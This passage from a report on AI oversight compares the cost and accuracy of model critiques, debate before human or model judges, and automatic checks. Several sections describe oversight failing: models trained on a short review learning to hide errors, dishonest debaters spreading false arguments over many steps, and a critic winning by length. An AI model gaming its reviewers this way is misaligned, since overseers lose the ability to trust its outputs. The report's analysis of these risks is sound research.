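A model can also point out possible faults and leave the verdict to a person. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it made fewer false reports than the model alone. OpenAI built it mainly because ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming too subtle for its trainers to spot, so the aim was more to improve judgments than to make them cheaper.

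Whether critiques save money depends on how long they take to read and check. Suppose a physician finds two flaws in a 15-minute review, at a cost of $12.50 per flaw. If critiques help the physician find three, the cost per flaw falls as long as the review takes less than 22.5 minutes. A critic that reports many false flaws could easily make the review take longer than that.

AI assistance doesn't always help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people who received AI help did no better overall than the comparison groups, even though participants in the second study were more committed and had extra time to check facts online. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had found that people working with a model did better than both the model alone and people alone. The results may differ partly because the later studies used a model that was already highly accurate, which left people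 less to add.

An experiment has to record both time and accuracy to show whether help is worth its cost. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes one that recorded both. Participants checked whether court cases met a list of requirements, either alone or with an AI tool's recommendations and citations. Court staff usually spend about four minutes on a case, and the less experienced participants had up to ten. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. A tight time limit can therefore cause wrong approvals when people work slowly, and the average time per case would not reveal them.

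A critic may not need to be stronger than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of the problems from two years of a maths competition criticised the answers of one that solved 71.7%. After revising its answers, the stronger model solved 75%, which is only about two more problems out of 60. The critiques took no expert time.

### Debate before a human judge

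In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The method relies on it being harder to lie than to expose a lie. If that holds, a person who couldn't check an answer alone can still tell which side is right. Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong in half of the cases.

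In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges about science-fiction stories the judges hadn't read. The debaters, mostly students from a university debate team, had read the stories and could show the judges short quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as the debaters. Judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time.

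Later studies used questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific topics such as mirror life, with judges picked so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Where the table has an arrow, the figures are accuracy before and after the judge read the arguments.

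| Study | One adviser | Debate | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 74% | 84% | 4.0 rounds with an adviser, 2.7 with debate |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% | about 9 minutes |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream beliefs | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | about 11 minutes |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% | up to 600 words of debate to read |

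The nine-minute figure is just over 1,000 hours divided by 6,476 judgments, so it is right only if the hours cover all of those judgments. Two of the studies report the length of the exchange instead of minutes.

Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, measured in rounds. But debaters wrote more per round than a single adviser did, so judges had only about 11% less to read (about 3,600 characters instead of 4,000). Judges also wrote fewer replies, which would have saved some time.

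Saving time sometimes made the verdicts worse. Judges lost a small part of their score for every extra round, and in a third of the debates they judged wrongly, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Requiring one more round in those cases would be a fix that adds little to the cost. But Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript, so a developer can probably leave out the questions.

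The (2q − 1)² rule from the comparison of two classifiers, where q is accuracy, can help weigh accuracy against cost. If mistakes are independent, an 88% accurate verdict is worth 0.58 of a perfect one, a 78% accurate verdict 0.31 and a 60% accurate verdict 0.04. One verdict after a debate (88%) is therefore worth about 14 unaided ones (60%), so debate would be good value even if it took ten times as long.

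#### When a non-expert with debate is cheaper than an expert

Debate could also save money by replacing a physician with someone who charges less. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports paying judges $4.50 for a session expected to take 15 minutes, including instructions and a practice round. The researchers excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast, so each usable verdict cost about $4.88 before bonuses and platform fees.

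A physician's verdict costs $25 in the running example and is about 87% accurate, based on the rate of disagreement in HealthBench. By the same rule, a $4.88 verdict gives more information per dollar than the physician's if it is more than about 66% accurate. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study were far above that level, and the mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims were slightly above it. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study were below it even after the debate.

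None of these studies used a physician's questions, so the comparison shows how accurate debate would have to be in medicine, but not whether it would be that accurate. The rule also assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but one persuasive false argument could fool most of them.

The most favourable results for debate come from the story questions, where debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see and the judge could trust the quotations. A medical debate would need a similarly trustworthy source to quote, such as a treatment guideline. The debaters' skill matters too. When Michael and colleagues replaced the students with GPT-4, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with one adviser, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

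Khan and colleagues found that judges were more reliable when they felt confident. Discarding verdicts with confidence below 75% raised accuracy to 94% but left only 65% of the questions. Discarding them wastes money when comparing two systems, because the lost verdicts outweigh the gain in accuracy. It makes more sense when each verdict matters on its own and the developer can send the doubtful cases to an expert.

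Several judges can also vote on the same debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. Some of the same judges discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, and their individual accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). On this evidence, paying for more votes looks like a better use of a developer's money than paying for discussion.

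A model judge could still be better value than a human one. Five commercial models answered Carro and colleagues' questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, while individual human judges reached 57.6% after reading one. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. The models probably knew many of the answers from their training, so these results don't show how well they would judge questions that are new to them.

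#### Asking the judge to check one step

Judges in the experiments read the whole debate. In theory, the savings could be much larger if they read only part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that human time is "one of the most expensive resources" and calculate how little of a debate a judge has to read.

Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with about a million simple yes-or-no steps:

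1. One debater writes down the result of every step.
2. The other accepts the calculation or names one step that is wrong.
3. The judge reads which step it is, then checks the claimed result of that step against its two inputs.

If the calculation is right, the second debater can't name a faulty step. If it is wrong, at least one step must be faulty, and a capable opponent can find it. The number of yes-or-no facts (bits) the judge has to read is at most:

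bits read = log₂(number of steps) + 3

That is about 23 for a million steps, and doubling the number of steps adds only one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead counts how often a debate needs human judgment, which is closer to the number of judgments a developer pays for.

Neither number converts directly into minutes, because checking one step of a medical argument may require reading a patient's whole history. The result also assumes that the judge checks the step correctly. But if a physician could settle the disputed step in 15 minutes, the verdict would cost $25, however long the rest of the argument was.

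#### Debate with a model as the judge

Much recent work on debate leaves people out of training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons: human labels are expensive and often produced before training starts, while model labels are easier to exploit.

Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the training described above. The critic produced an argument that each solution was wrong, and the weak judge read both sides before deciding. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, then fell much less as training continued. The smaller decline matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

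The critic was hard to control. Until the team limited how much it could write, it won almost every case by writing more, because the judge favoured long arguments. Training also took longer to reach its peak. So the method replaces expert time with computing and researchers' time spent adjusting the rules.

### Automatic checks and the gap they leave

An answer key gave better results than either kind of model judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the model for matching known answers, its accuracy peaked at 77.3%. They point out that a developer who had the correct answers would use them instead of a model judge.

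This advantage gives developers a reason to concentrate training on work that a program can check, such as maths and code. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The paper notes that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. When the researchers had frontier agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

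Models get far more practice on tasks where checking their work costs almost nothing, which could explain part of that gap. Kapoor and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the cost of supervision, though. Open-ended research may just be harder, and a reviewer can reject a paper for being unoriginal even when its calculations are all correct.

### When checking one output takes days

Some work has no answer key and takes an expert days to check, such as a long research report or a large program. At $100 an hour, three working days cost $2,400. Checking 1,000 outputs would cost $2.4 million and take one person about 12 years.

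The $25,000 in the running example would buy ten such checks. Even if all ten outputs passed, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 26%. Ten checks are enough to reveal a model that fails most of the time, but too few to show that a model is safe.

Most developers would settle for a shorter review, which may miss the hardest errors. Suppose 15% of a model's reports contain an obvious error and another 5% contain one that takes three days to find. A 15-minute review catches all the obvious errors and none of the others. If the developer trains the model to pass this review, the measured error rate could fall from 15% to zero while at least 5% of the reports are still wrong. The true error rate could even rise, because the training rewards a report with a well-hidden error as much as a correct one.

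When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, accuracy fell, which shows that this can happen with a model judge. They also cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can encourage convincing answers that contain factual mistakes.

Choosing harder examples for people to label doesn't solve the problem by itself. Lightman and colleagues could find convincing wrong solutions only because a program had already checked the final answers. When reports have no answer key to check against, this method can't pick out the convincing ones that are wrong.

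Supporters of assisted judging reply that a model can search the whole report for errors, so the expert only has to confirm an error by checking the passage the model points to. If that takes 15 minutes instead of 24 hours, the expert's time falls by a factor of 96. If critiques exposed half of the hidden errors in the example, the share of reports with an undetected error would fall from 5% to 2.5%. Results from OpenAI's critic models and from debates about stories the judges had not read support this reply.

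Debate depends on the critic being able to find the error and the judge being able to recognise it when someone points it out. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate without special training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A dishonest debater could also spread a false argument over so many steps that nobody can say where it goes wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a further study in which every method tested, including debate, worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

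A developer can test the reply on its own work by planting known errors, as people did when they inserted bugs into code to train and test CriticGPT. If physicians spent 15 minutes on each of 50 reports with a planted error, the reviews would cost $1,250. If they found 40 of the errors, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. But errors that people plant may be easier to find than those a model learns to hide, so a high detection rate is weaker evidence than a low one.

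### Does cost decide which methods developers use?

The history of step labels is the best evidence that cost determines the choice of oversight method. OpenAI bought about a million of them in 2023 and cited their expense as the reason for using a model's labels in its follow-up experiments. Other teams soon found ways to do without human labelers, and training then moved towards tasks that can be checked automatically. Cost also explains smaller decisions, such as collecting only one label for most InstructGPT comparisons.

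Cost doesn't always decide the choice of oversight method. Lightman and colleagues could already check final answers automatically, without human labels. OpenAI still paid for step labels because it expected them to produce a more reliable reward model, and they did.

Performance also helps to explain why some developers later avoided step-level rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained why these rewards hadn't worked well for its reasoning model R1. Only one of the problems it mentioned, that human labelling is hard to scale, is mainly about the cost of people. The others are that steps are hard to define, that automatic labels may be poor, and that models learn to exploit the reward model.

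Human verdicts would be too slow for much of training even if they were free. Under Mechanize's assumptions of 64 attempts per task and five training runs, 1,000 tasks would require 320,000 verdicts. If each verdict took 15 minutes, 100 physicians working full time would need 20 weeks to finish. The model also changes as it trains, so the verdicts have to be on its latest attempts.

Consistency and confidentiality are also reasons to automate. In *EuroExec*, two experts' rankings of the same answers agreed less with each other than with a model judge's. A reward that varies with the grader is harder to learn from. Labs that want to keep their plans private have a reason to avoid an outside workforce of thousands, regardless of price.

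For maths and code, automatic checks are cheaper, faster, more consistent and easier to keep private than human verdicts, and they gave the best results in Kenton and colleagues' comparison. Because all of these reasons favour automatic checks, nobody can tell from the choice alone which mattered most. A better test of the influence of cost would be a case where a developer gave up a human method that worked better and was fast enough, purely to save money. None of the cases here clearly fits that description.

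Developers keep paying for expert judgment where no automatic check exists. Makers of AI models provided most of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, although model judges would have cost them a small fraction as much. The evidence suggests that cost strongly affects how many expert judgments a developer buys and where it uses them, but doesn't by itself determine the oversight method.
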